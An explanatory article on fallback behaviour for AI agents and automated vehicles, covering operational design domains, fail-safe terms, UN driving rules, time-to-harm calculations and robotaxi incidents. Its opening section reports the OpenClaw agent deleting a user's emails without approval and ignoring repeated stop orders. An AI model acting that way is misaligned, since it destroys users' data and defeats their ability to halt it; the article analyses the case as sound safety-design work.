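# Safe fallback behaviour for AI agents outside their validated conditions

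## What does it mean for an AI agent to fall back safely?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. Developers test an agent under certain conditions, but in use it will sometimes operate outside them. A fallback is the response developers have planned for those cases. The agent may continue with fewer permissions, stop, undo what it did or pass the task to a person. Most of the terms for these responses come from automated driving, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to agents.

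A small case from February 2026 shows the problem. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had let the open-source agent OpenClaw manage a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In her account, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, the step in which agent software condenses earlier text because a model can take in only so much at once. The condensed text left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began to delete emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening, Yue asked it what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice ordered it to stop. It kept issuing commands until she ran to the computer that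 hosted it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

### Why the weeks of testing did not help

To validate an agent is to gather evidence, under stated circumstances, that it does its task at an acceptable risk. Those circumstances are its validated conditions. Yue's weeks with the test inbox were an informal validation, and a successful one. But her account suggests that the small inbox never triggered compaction. Write C for the event that compaction occurs during a run. Then

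P(failure) = P(C) · P(failure | C) + P(not C) · P(failure | not C).

On the test inbox, P(C) was close to zero, so the first term was negligible whatever the value of P(failure | C). A thousand more runs on that inbox would not have helped to estimate P(failure | C). On the real inbox, P(C) was close to one, so the total risk of failure was nearly equal to P(failure | C), which was still unknown.

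Evidence carries over when the new conditions exercise the same mechanisms as the old ones, but nobody can tell in advance which differences matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures robustness separately from success. The researchers ran tasks under normal conditions and again after changes that ought to be harmless (reordered data fields, altered tool interfaces, reworded instructions), then took the ratio of the two success rates. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, their overall reliability score, which combines robustness with consistency between runs and the quality of the agents' stated confidence, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved much more. Stronger models have appeared since, so the size of that gap may have changed. It is still worth measuring, because an agent with a high benchmark average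 could perform at any level under conditions the benchmark leaves out.

### The terms

The standard definitions come from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The current edition of its J3016 document, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the *operational design domain* (ODD) as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system or one of its features was specifically designed. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A developer can declare an ODD wider than the validated conditions, because an ODD describes what the system was designed for, while validation depends on evidence from tests.

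*Fallback* is the response to a relevant system failure or to an exit from the ODD. A person may respond by taking over the driving, or the person or the system may bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the series of driving actions by which the vehicle tries to get there. A *fallback-ready user* is a person who need not supervise the automation but must be able to take over when it issues a request. (The new United Nations rules use "fallback user" for a similar role, as the glossary *Automated Driving Roles* records.)

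A second group of terms describes how a system behaves once something in it has failed. Engineers had used these terms loosely, often without defining them, until *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) proposed a scheme based on the *safe state*, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For a given combination of faults f, o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 otherwise. The other criterion is how the remaining performance compares with the nominal level.

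| Term | o(f) | Performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | nominal or better | a spare steering motor supplies the full torque |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | below nominal | a car with an engine fault limps home at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | 0 | function ceases | an automated car parks off the road, where it poses no unreasonable risk |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | not relevant | the system cannot maintain a safe state |

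These labels describe how a system responds to a particular fault, and they can differ between a component and the whole system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two electric motors. If one motor fails and stops applying torque, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply the full nominal torque, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to steer safely. Similarly, a mail tool that refuses all calls after an error may be fail-safe on its own, but that doesn't establish that the agent depending on it is fail-safe.

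A vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state, although a draft of one ISO standard equated the two. Stolte and colleagues rightly distinguish them, because the definition of a safe state includes a risk threshold, while that of a minimal risk condition describes only a stopped vehicle and the purpose of stopping. A car stopped in a fast lane can meet the second definition while the risk to everyone behind it is well above an acceptable level. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, report an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions about braking and reaction times, that fallback could count as unsafe.

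Regulators know that stopping can itself be unsafe. SAE International's April proposal on the UN rules, *ADS* (2026), noted that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached its "mitigated risk condition" (the UN's term) in an unsafe place. The right way to stop also varies. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives two examples: a motorway car with a minor sensor fault might make for the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once. For an agent, the equivalent of stopping in the fast lane is halting between two steps that belong together, such as after charging a customer but before placing the order.

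### What sets a fallback off

The driving standards name two triggers for fallback. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy, lists both a failure that affects the driving and a violation of the ODD's limits. Part of a system can fail in ordinary surroundings, as when an agent's search tool times out or its database password expires, and an error message often appears. When the surroundings leave the validated conditions, every component may still be working as its makers intended. Compaction, for example, is a normal function of agent software, and it ran because the inbox was large.

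Neither event triggers a response until some component or person detects it. Under J3016, the driving system determines when a change in conditions requires fallback. If the surroundings leave the validated conditions and nothing detects the change, no fallback starts and the agent carries on with its full authority. This was the situation in the inbox run until its owner looked at the screen. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that applies the ODD and the minimal risk condition to agents, states that execution outside the ODD invalidates every guarantee that depends on it, however capable the system is.

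They also observe that out-of-distribution detection does not close the gap. It flags inputs that differ from a model's training data, but it does not determine whether the world is inside the ODD. Every message in a very large inbox of ordinary emails might pass such a check. Component failures can also escape detection. A silent fault returns a plausible but wrong result and no error message, so an agent may work for an hour from an out-of-date price list without any sign of a problem.

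### The time condition

A correct response that comes too late is of no use. Every fallback must satisfy

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm),

where t(harm) runs from the moment the fault or exit occurs to the moment harm follows if nothing intervenes. The condition is an old one in car engineering. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the time to detect a fault and the time to react to it must together be shorter than the "fault tolerant time interval", as *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applied the same intervals to networked software. ISO 26262 counts deciding as part of reacting. For agents it deserves a term of its own, because the decision may have to wait for a second model or for a person who is at lunch.

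ISO 26262 also restricts harm to physical injury, so anyone applying the condition to an office agent must first decide what counts as harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent in Yue's inbox irrecoverably deleted one message per second and that she could tolerate losing 50. Then t(harm) is 50 seconds from the first deletion. Her time stamps give only whole minutes, but more than two minutes must have passed between the question at 6:00 and the last order at 6:03, and the agent was still running. The manual route therefore took more than 120 seconds, but only 50 were available.

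A monitor separate from the agent could count deletions for which it finds no recorded approval. If it takes 3 seconds to detect the pattern, 1 second to apply a fixed rule and 4 seconds to revoke the agent's access to the mailbox, the owner loses about eight messages in those 8 seconds. At ten deletions per second, however, the fiftieth message is gone after 5 seconds, so the monitor is also too late.

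A designer can also satisfy the inequality by increasing t(harm). If "delete" only moves a message to a folder that keeps it for 30 days, t(harm) grows from 50 seconds to 30 days, and even a slow person has time to act. This is rarely possible in cars, because a vehicle at speed does not become safe the instant its computer switches off. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) therefore requires the system to keep operating after a failure wherever deactivation cannot reach a safe state at once, and to finish switching to the backup within the fault tolerant interval. In either setting, the inequality fails if nothing detects that the system has left its validated conditions, because t(detect) then has no upper limit before the harm occurs.

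### Four responses, and why driving is the model

In degraded mode, an agent keeps working, but its operators limit it to fewer permissions or shorter runs, or check its work more often. Stopping means the agent takes no further action, which is safe only if the unfinished state it leaves behind is tolerable. Undoing means reversing earlier actions or, where exact reversal is impossible, compensating for them with another action, such as a refund. In a handover, a person receives the task and the information needed to continue it.

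These responses can be combined. For example, an agent might lose permission to delete, restore what it had already deleted, and then wait for its owner. Bensalem and colleagues describe the first step, restricting the agent, as an "autonomy envelope" that limits its level of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it can run before a checkpoint. All three limits tighten as conditions get worse. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a related "operational envelope", a formal statement of what an agent may do and which conditions must hold at each step.

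Automated driving is the usual model for safe fallback because the same questions had to be settled there earlier and in public, on open roads where other people see fallbacks go wrong. An automated vehicle has declared limits, a planned response for when it reaches them and, in some designs, a person with a predefined role in that response. Regulation has followed, with a UN forum adopting the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Rabanser and colleagues also draw on aviation and nuclear power, where certification likewise requires systems to degrade predictably.

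The driving standards fit AI agents imperfectly. An ODD for a car describes roads, weather and traffic, and Bensalem and colleagues had to add authorisation rules and social context to adapt the idea to agents. The larger gap is that the driving standards offer no pattern for undoing actions, because a car cannot take back a manoeuvre. Designers of agents have to look to network operations for one. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes that every level of autonomy have its own protocol for rolling back changes, along with its own list of permitted tools and checks that the agent cannot bypass.

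## What must an automated vehicle do when it reaches its limits?

A car cannot undo a manoeuvre, so the rules for automated driving focus on who acts next and how the vehicle stops. A motorway lane-keeping system may rely on the person in the driving seat, but a robotaxi with nobody in that seat has to complete the fallback itself.

### Who performs the fallback?

SAE International's J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The levels differ in who performs the *dynamic driving task* (the moment-to-moment steering, braking, watching and reacting) and who performs the fallback.

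| Level | Who watches the road while the system is active | Who performs the fallback | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the driver | the driver | limited |
| 3 | the system | the fallback-ready user, who becomes the driver | limited |
| 4 | the system | the system | limited |
| 5 | the system | the system | none: the ODD is unlimited |

At Level 2 there is no real handover, because the driver remains responsible throughout. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, holds that a human driver must continuously supervise such features. At Level 3 the person may look away from the road but must take over on request. J3016 expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and the user then either drives on or brings the car to a minimal risk condition. J3016 does not require a Level 3 system to reach that condition by itself, but a Level 4 system must be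 able to. A Level 5 system can never leave its ODD, but it still needs a fallback because its parts can fail.

From Level 3 upwards, engineers call the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task an *automated driving system* (ADS). According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), European rules define an ADS partly by its ability to recognise its own ODD limits and technical malfunctions. Without that ability, a system would depend on somebody else to start the fallback, so a Level 3 user could not safely look away.

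ISO 34503 covers how to specify an ODD, which J3016 leaves open. It uses the term *ODD border* for the attribute or combination of attributes that marks the ODD's limit. Combinations matter because a system may cope with heavy rain and with darkness but not with both at once. According to Brettin and colleagues, a vehicle that reaches the border must start a minimal risk manoeuvre or a transition to a fallback-ready user.

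The other standard, ISO 23793-1, covers the manoeuvre itself, for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. According to ISO's summary (2024), it distinguishes a stop in a traffic lane from a stop on the road shoulder, gives principles for choosing between them based on the state of the vehicle and the traffic, and allows certain changes of type after a manoeuvre has begun. It also sets minimum control requirements for two basic manoeuvres: a straight stop, in which the car only brakes, and an in-lane stop, in which it also steers to follow its lane. The standard does not cover how a system detects that it needs a manoeuvre, so a vehicle could carry out the stop correctly and still be dangerous because it began too late.

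### UN Regulation 157, step by step

The most exact public rules for a Level 3 fallback are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping systems. (UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules.) A driver may activate such a system only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the system's maximum permitted speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

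The procedure begins with an event that the system cannot or should not handle to the end. A *planned event* is known in advance, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. An *unplanned event* is unknown in advance but very likely to happen at some point, and the Regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. Both require the system to issue a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. For a planned event, the system must issue the demand early enough that the car will stop before reaching the event if the driver never reacts. For an unplanned event, or a failure that affects its operation, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

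The system must also check, before anything goes wrong, that the driver could respond to a transition demand. It must issue a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as eye movements, conscious head or body movements, or use of the vehicle's controls. Unless at least two criteria have separately confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds, the system must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep therefore triggers the fallback even on a clear road in perfect weather. The takeover studies discussed later address whether eye movements indicate that someone is fit to drive.

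The system keeps driving during the transition phase. It may slow the car, but it may not stop it unless the situation requires it, for example because an obstacle blocks the lane. The on-board displays the driver was using for other things switch off as soon as the demand begins, and the warning must escalate within four seconds. The driver can override the system at any time.

If the driver still has not taken over, the system must perform what the Regulation calls a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the start of the demand to take over. The system switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, unless the driver takes over first. It must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of full braking on a dry road and gives the traffic behind some chance to react. It may brake harder very briefly, as a jolt to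 rouse the driver, or after a severe failure.

The 10-second wait has an exception. After a severe failure the manoeuvre may start at once. The Regulation distinguishes two kinds:

- A *severe system failure* affects safe operation and has a very low probability, like the failure of an electronic control unit. The loss of one sensor does not qualify unless some other influence makes it dangerous.
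- A *severe vehicle failure* would also affect manual driving, as when the brakes fail, the power supply is lost or a tyre suddenly loses pressure.

The exception is reasonable in both cases. A system without its control unit may not be able to drive for another 10 seconds. If the brakes have failed, the driver would take over the same damaged car, so waiting would gain little.

The minimum risk manoeuvre is also separate from the *emergency manoeuvre*, which is the system's response to an imminent collision. The Regulation treats a collision as imminent when a braking demand below 5 m/s² could not avoid it. The system then acts without waiting for the driver, because avoiding collisions is part of the driving task, which the system must keep performing while a transition demand is pending.

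### How much road the procedure uses

The two figures, 10 seconds and 4 m/s², determine how far a car travels if its driver never responds. At constant speed v for a waiting time t, followed by constant braking at a rate a, the distance is

d = v · t + v² / (2a).

With t = 10 s and a = 4 m/s², the results for the old and the new speed limit are as follows.

| Speed | Distance while waiting | Distance while braking | Total | Time to standstill |
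|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) | 166.7 m | 34.7 m | 201.4 m | 14.2 s |
| 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) | 361.1 m | 163.0 m | 524.1 m | 19.0 s |

At either speed, the car covers most of the distance during the wait. But braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so its share rises from about a sixth to almost a third at the higher speed. Gentler braking or a longer wait would add to these totals. The car could stop in a shorter distance if it slowed down during the transition phase. For example, a car that starts at 130 km/h and slows at only 1 m/s² for the 10 seconds needs about 396 m in all.

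By this calculation, a car travelling at a steady 130 km/h towards a planned exit must issue the demand at least 524 m before the exit. A digital map makes this easy.

Unplanned events are harder to handle. Suppose the sensors detect missing lane markings 200 m ahead. At 60 km/h, the full procedure just about fits into that distance. At 130 km/h, the car gets there after 5.5 seconds, when the driver still has 4.5 seconds left to respond. The system must then either drive on safely without the markings or slow down on its own. If an obstacle blocks the road at the same distance, a car travelling at 130 km/h must start braking within about one second, because stopping at 4 m/s² takes 163 m. A Level 3 system therefore needs some ability to keep driving past the point where it requests a takeover. Accordingly, the Regulation requires the active system to manage all situations, including failures,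 and ties its maximum speed to the sensors' capability under current conditions.

Designers cannot make the driver respond faster, so they have to keep t(harm) long enough for the driver to respond. They can do this by limiting the vehicle's speed, detecting the event from further away, or building a system that can keep operating for a while in conditions it should soon leave.

### What the 2026 rules add

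Regulation 157 covers one function on one type of road. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted two broader instruments, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which apply to any feature that performs the whole driving task within an ODD, from Level 3 upwards. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they share a technical core but differ in legal force. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada, and is a template that each country may or may not turn into national law.

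Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The forum voted on 24 June, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. The formal notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. The Regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of the members object.

The new rules also differ from Regulation 157 in how a manufacturer shows that its system is safe. It has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than pass a fixed set of tests. It does so with a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, which an authority or assessor reviews. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring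 in service than on pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, from the UN vehicle document tracking service GlobalAutoRegs. The rules still contain some numbers. For example, an amendment of May 2026 added a deceleration of 4 m/s² next to the entry on fallback in an annex table of the global regulation.

The rules divide automated features by whether they need a person ready to take over. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from a vehicle-security company, an ADSF-1 feature requires a *fallback user* who resumes control on request, and the system must verify that this user is ready before the transfer. An ADSF-2 feature operates without a fallback user, so its fallback cannot depend on anyone in the vehicle, even someone who could drive. The division resembles the one between Levels 3 and 4, except that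 an ADSF-1 feature must also be able to stop the car if the transfer fails.

The rules for how the system should transfer control to the user are still being negotiated. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted change requests, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They say the adopted text does not clearly define when a deactivation started by the system begins. They don't want an advance notice to the user to count as the start, presumably because the notice period would then use up time available for the transfer. They also want the system to reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and to increase it again if the vehicle responds unsafely.

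Two of the five sponsors' other requests would bring the new rules closer to Regulation 157. One would suspend non-driving activities that the vehicle provides, such as films, at the start of the transfer. The other would require the system to end the transfer and fall back by itself if the user is not "suitably engaged" when the time runs out. Under the adopted rules, signs of engagement include the direction of the user's gaze and contact with the steering wheel. The sponsors would replace the steering-wheel criterion with a physical position from which the user can operate the controls, and would also require proof that the user has responded appropriately. This last addition seems the most valuable, because an appropriate response is at least some evidence that the user understands what is happening, which a person can fail to do while holding the wheel and facing the road.

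When no person takes over, both kinds of feature fall back to a *mitigated risk condition*. The rules establish when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be at a full stop with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. The guidance lists four possible places to stop: in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway after taking an exit, or in the nearest parking spot.

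The word "mitigated" fits this range because it implies only that the stop reduced the risk, so it can describe a stop in the lane even where a shoulder would have been better. "Minimal" implies that no available alternative carried less risk, which would be difficult to prove for a particular stop. Delegates were still removing the older term in spring 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists one amendment that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex. The new term describes more accurately what a vehicle can achieve, but it also sets a lower standard, which leads to a dispute about which stops should count as a success.

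### Does a stop in an unsafe place count?

In April 2026, SAE International sent the drafting group two proposals on this point. The first, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), addressed a passage in the draft guidance that would have allowed ADSF-2 features to meet a lower standard for the final stop than ADSF-1 features. SAE considered this an error and argued that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the ODD.

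The second was the reporting proposal mentioned earlier. SAE International noted that the regulation does not require reports of stops in unsafe places, does not define an "unsafe stop location", and does not require manufacturers to report conflicts during the manoeuvre as long as the vehicle eventually reaches the condition.

The two positions are compatible, but they leave a gap. A manufacturer must design for a safe stop, but under this heading it need not report that a stop turned out to be unsafe. Suppose a fleet performs 1,000 fallbacks. In 10 of them the vehicle never reaches the required condition, and in another 90 it stops in a live lane beside an empty shoulder. Only the first 10 would be reported as failures under this heading, giving a success rate of 99%. If the 90 lane stops also counted as failures, the rate would be 90%. Regulators who saw only the 99% figure could not tell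 whether the fleet was getting better or worse at choosing where to stop.

There are sensible reasons not to count every stop in a lane as a failure. Some roads have no shoulder, and some faults leave no time to reach one. A manufacturer that had to record every lane stop as a failure might also design its cars to travel further with a damaged sensor, which could be more dangerous than stopping. But it is difficult to distinguish unavoidable lane stops from those that a better system would have avoided.

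The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes two senses of "minimal risk condition" in J3016. The *attainable* condition is the best state the vehicle can achieve given the constraints of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition accounts for the vehicle and the surroundings but ignores the constraints of the ADS. According to the Center, J3016 defines the term in the attainable sense, but people often use it in the expected sense, as J3016 itself does in places.

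A car whose ADS has lost its view to the side cannot safely change lanes, so it stops in its lane, next to an empty shoulder. It has reached its attainable condition but not the expected one, because a properly working ADS could have steered the same car onto the shoulder. In a tunnel without a shoulder, a stop in the lane might satisfy both. If success meant reaching the attainable condition, every new limitation of the ADS would lower the standard, and a sufficiently bad system would always succeed. The expected condition is therefore the better measure of the automation's performance.

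Even a car that has reached its expected condition, like the one in the tunnel, may not be in a safe state. For each stop, it makes sense to record whether a working system could have reached a better place and how much risk remained once the vehicle had stopped. The manufacturer can use the first finding to decide whether to improve the ADS. The second may be a reason to exclude the tunnel from the ODD.

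Current documents classify a stop in the lane differently. The draft UN guidance accepts it as an end state for a mitigated risk condition. J3016, as Brettin and colleagues point out, gives it as an example of a *failure mitigation strategy*, which the standard distinguishes from achieving a minimal risk condition and leaves out of its scope. Industry has begun to work on the vocabulary. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) offers a taxonomy of stopped conditions for vehicles that only an ADS drives. The UN group has postponed explaining how the two kinds of feature would differ in their fallbacks. A proposal of 30 April 2026 removed the explanation because the experts had not fully explored the differences and preferred not to speculate.

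The United Kingdom reopened the subject in October with a paper on how to define the mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk, and what obligations remain once the vehicle has stopped. A separate British list of defects in the rules, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the lack of provisions for reactivating a system after a fault has cleared. Under Regulation 157, a car may not move off after a minimum risk manoeuvre without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle. A robotaxi has no driver to do either, so its rules will have to handle reactivation differently. Some of the stops described in the next section lasted long enough to make this question urgent.

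### When the remote operator loses the connection

Operators of driverless vehicles often have a person support the vehicle remotely, in one of two roles that J3016 defines. In *remote assistance*, the person gives the vehicle information or advice while the ADS continues to drive. In *remote driving*, the person performs all or part of the driving task in real time, typically with a steering wheel and pedals at a desk. Either can help a vehicle get past a situation that its ADS cannot handle.

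Brettin and colleagues use an example to show why this arrangement may have no fallback of its own. An automated vehicle reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it through the site and then disconnects so that the ADS can drive on. If the connection fails halfway through, the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the ADS cannot be relied on to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre because it was not designed to function on the construction site. The vehicle is then in what Brettin and colleagues call an undefined state. It might brake as hard as it can with another car close behind, or it might hit a worker.

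J3016 does not resolve the case, because neither of its two triggers for a fallback applies. A lost connection looks like a failure, but the standard exempts it and refers to failure mitigation instead. An ODD exit cannot occur either, since the vehicle left the ODD before the connection failed. (J3016 does tolerate brief operation outside the ODD after a sudden change, such as the onset of bad weather, but a planned drive through a construction site is not brief in that sense.)

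A common response is to operate only where the mobile network is good. Brettin and colleagues consider this inadequate, because it is almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. The risk from disconnection is

P(harm through loss) = P(loss) · P(harm | loss).

Better coverage reduces the first factor but never brings it to zero. A fleet that makes 1,000 remotely guided passages a day and loses the connection in one of every 10,000 will still have a disconnection about every ten days. The outcome then depends entirely on the second factor, which the proposal of Brettin and colleagues addresses.

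One proposal is to limit the operational design domain (ODD), for both the automated driving system and remote operation, to situations from which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition. A dedicated system on the vehicle, designed only for this purpose, would perform the manoeuvre. A remote operator could then take the vehicle through a construction site only if that system could bring it to an adequate stop from any point on the way, and a lost connection would trigger a defined manoeuvre. If the system could not do this, the site would be outside the ODD for the remote operator as well, and the vehicle would have to avoid it or stop before entering.

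The dedicated system has an easier task than the ADS because it only has to find a place to stop within a short distance, not a way through the site. It still has to perceive its surroundings, because Brettin and colleagues do not accept blind braking as a minimal risk manoeuvre. Blind braking may end in a minimal risk condition, but they do not consider that sufficient, since any other manoeuvre may do so too. In their view, a straight stop can qualify only if the system has first considered the vehicle's surroundings and the alternatives.

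Under the proposal, the developer has to prove that a manoeuvre is safe rather than that a mobile network is reliable. This is an improvement, because a developer can test a manoeuvre on a track and in simulation, whereas the network belongs to somebody else and changes from hour to hour. One difficulty is that the dedicated system may share sensors with the ADS, so the dust, cones or missing markings that put the site outside the ADS's limits could impair both. The developer would have to show that the two do not fail for the same reason. The other difficulty is commercial, because operators most want remote help in the places that the ADS cannot handle, and some of those places will fail the new test. Brettin and colleagues illustrate their idea with a use case, which does not show how many of those places would pass.

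Similarly, an AI agent that continues a task outside its validated conditions under a person's guidance needs a safe response for when that person stops answering. Telling the agent to ask a human is not a sufficient fallback if it has already begun something it cannot safely leave unfinished.

In its October 2026 paper on remote support, the United Kingdom suggested that the UN group might develop requirements for what an automated driving system must do when expected remote support does not arrive. NHTSA has listed remote assistance as a possible chapter of its updated guidance, which will be voluntary, and is due to take comments until July 2027.

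## What has gone wrong when automated vehicles fell back on real roads?

Fallbacks have not always reduced risk on public roads, although the rules assume that they do. In 2023 a robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over to a supposedly safer place. During a power cut in 2025, robotaxis sent so many requests for help at once that some stood in the street waiting for a response. In 2026 robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

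### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, was running driverless cars in San Francisco when the collision happened at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. The following January, Cruise (2024) filed the findings of two investigations with California's utilities regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into how the company dealt with officials after the collision, and one by the engineering firm Exponent into the technical cause.

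A woman was crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The Nissan was in the lane next to a Cruise robotaxi, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. Exponent reconstructed the sequence mainly from the robotaxi's data.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's contact with her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph without braking |
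| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; braking after this moment can no longer prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

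Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since drivers need more than a second to respond even to a hazard they expect. But an alert driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

Cruise's software selected its response to a collision based partly on the type of object and the side of the car it had struck. It determined the side from where it had tracked objects just before the impact. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, then detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and the software recorded a side impact. This triggered a milder response, in which the car moves to the outermost lane and stops there, instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact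 would have triggered.

Even with this response, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in the car's stored map, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find another.

Exponent ruled out the software's inconsistent classification of the woman as a contributing factor, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. This reflects worse on the design than a misclassification would, because the software allowed the car to move after a side impact with a possible pedestrian. Her safety therefore depended on the software correctly identifying which side of the car had hit her.

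Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A monitor for broken components therefore had nothing to detect until the left rear wheel began to turn at a different rate from the others. That mismatch put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, and it stopped. By then it had been pulling over for about four seconds, and the woman's feet and lower legs had been in view of a side camera the whole time.

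### The San Francisco outage of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and affected some 130,000 customers, about 21,000 of whom still had no power on Sunday morning. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos from that day of several driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

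The cars belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and could handle dark traffic signals. According to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but with so many out, the requests spiked and formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

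Requesting help is a sensible fallback for one uncertain car, but the whole fleet shares the people who answer. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars are on the road and each has a 1% chance of waiting for an answer at any given moment. On average, about 10 are waiting, and if the cars run into difficulty independently, there are almost never more than 25. If an outage raises every car's chance to 20%, about 200 are waiting, which is more than a team staffed for ordinary days can handle.

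Stanford CIS noted that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate problem, because a remote assistant could answer one car correctly and still leave it blocked by others.

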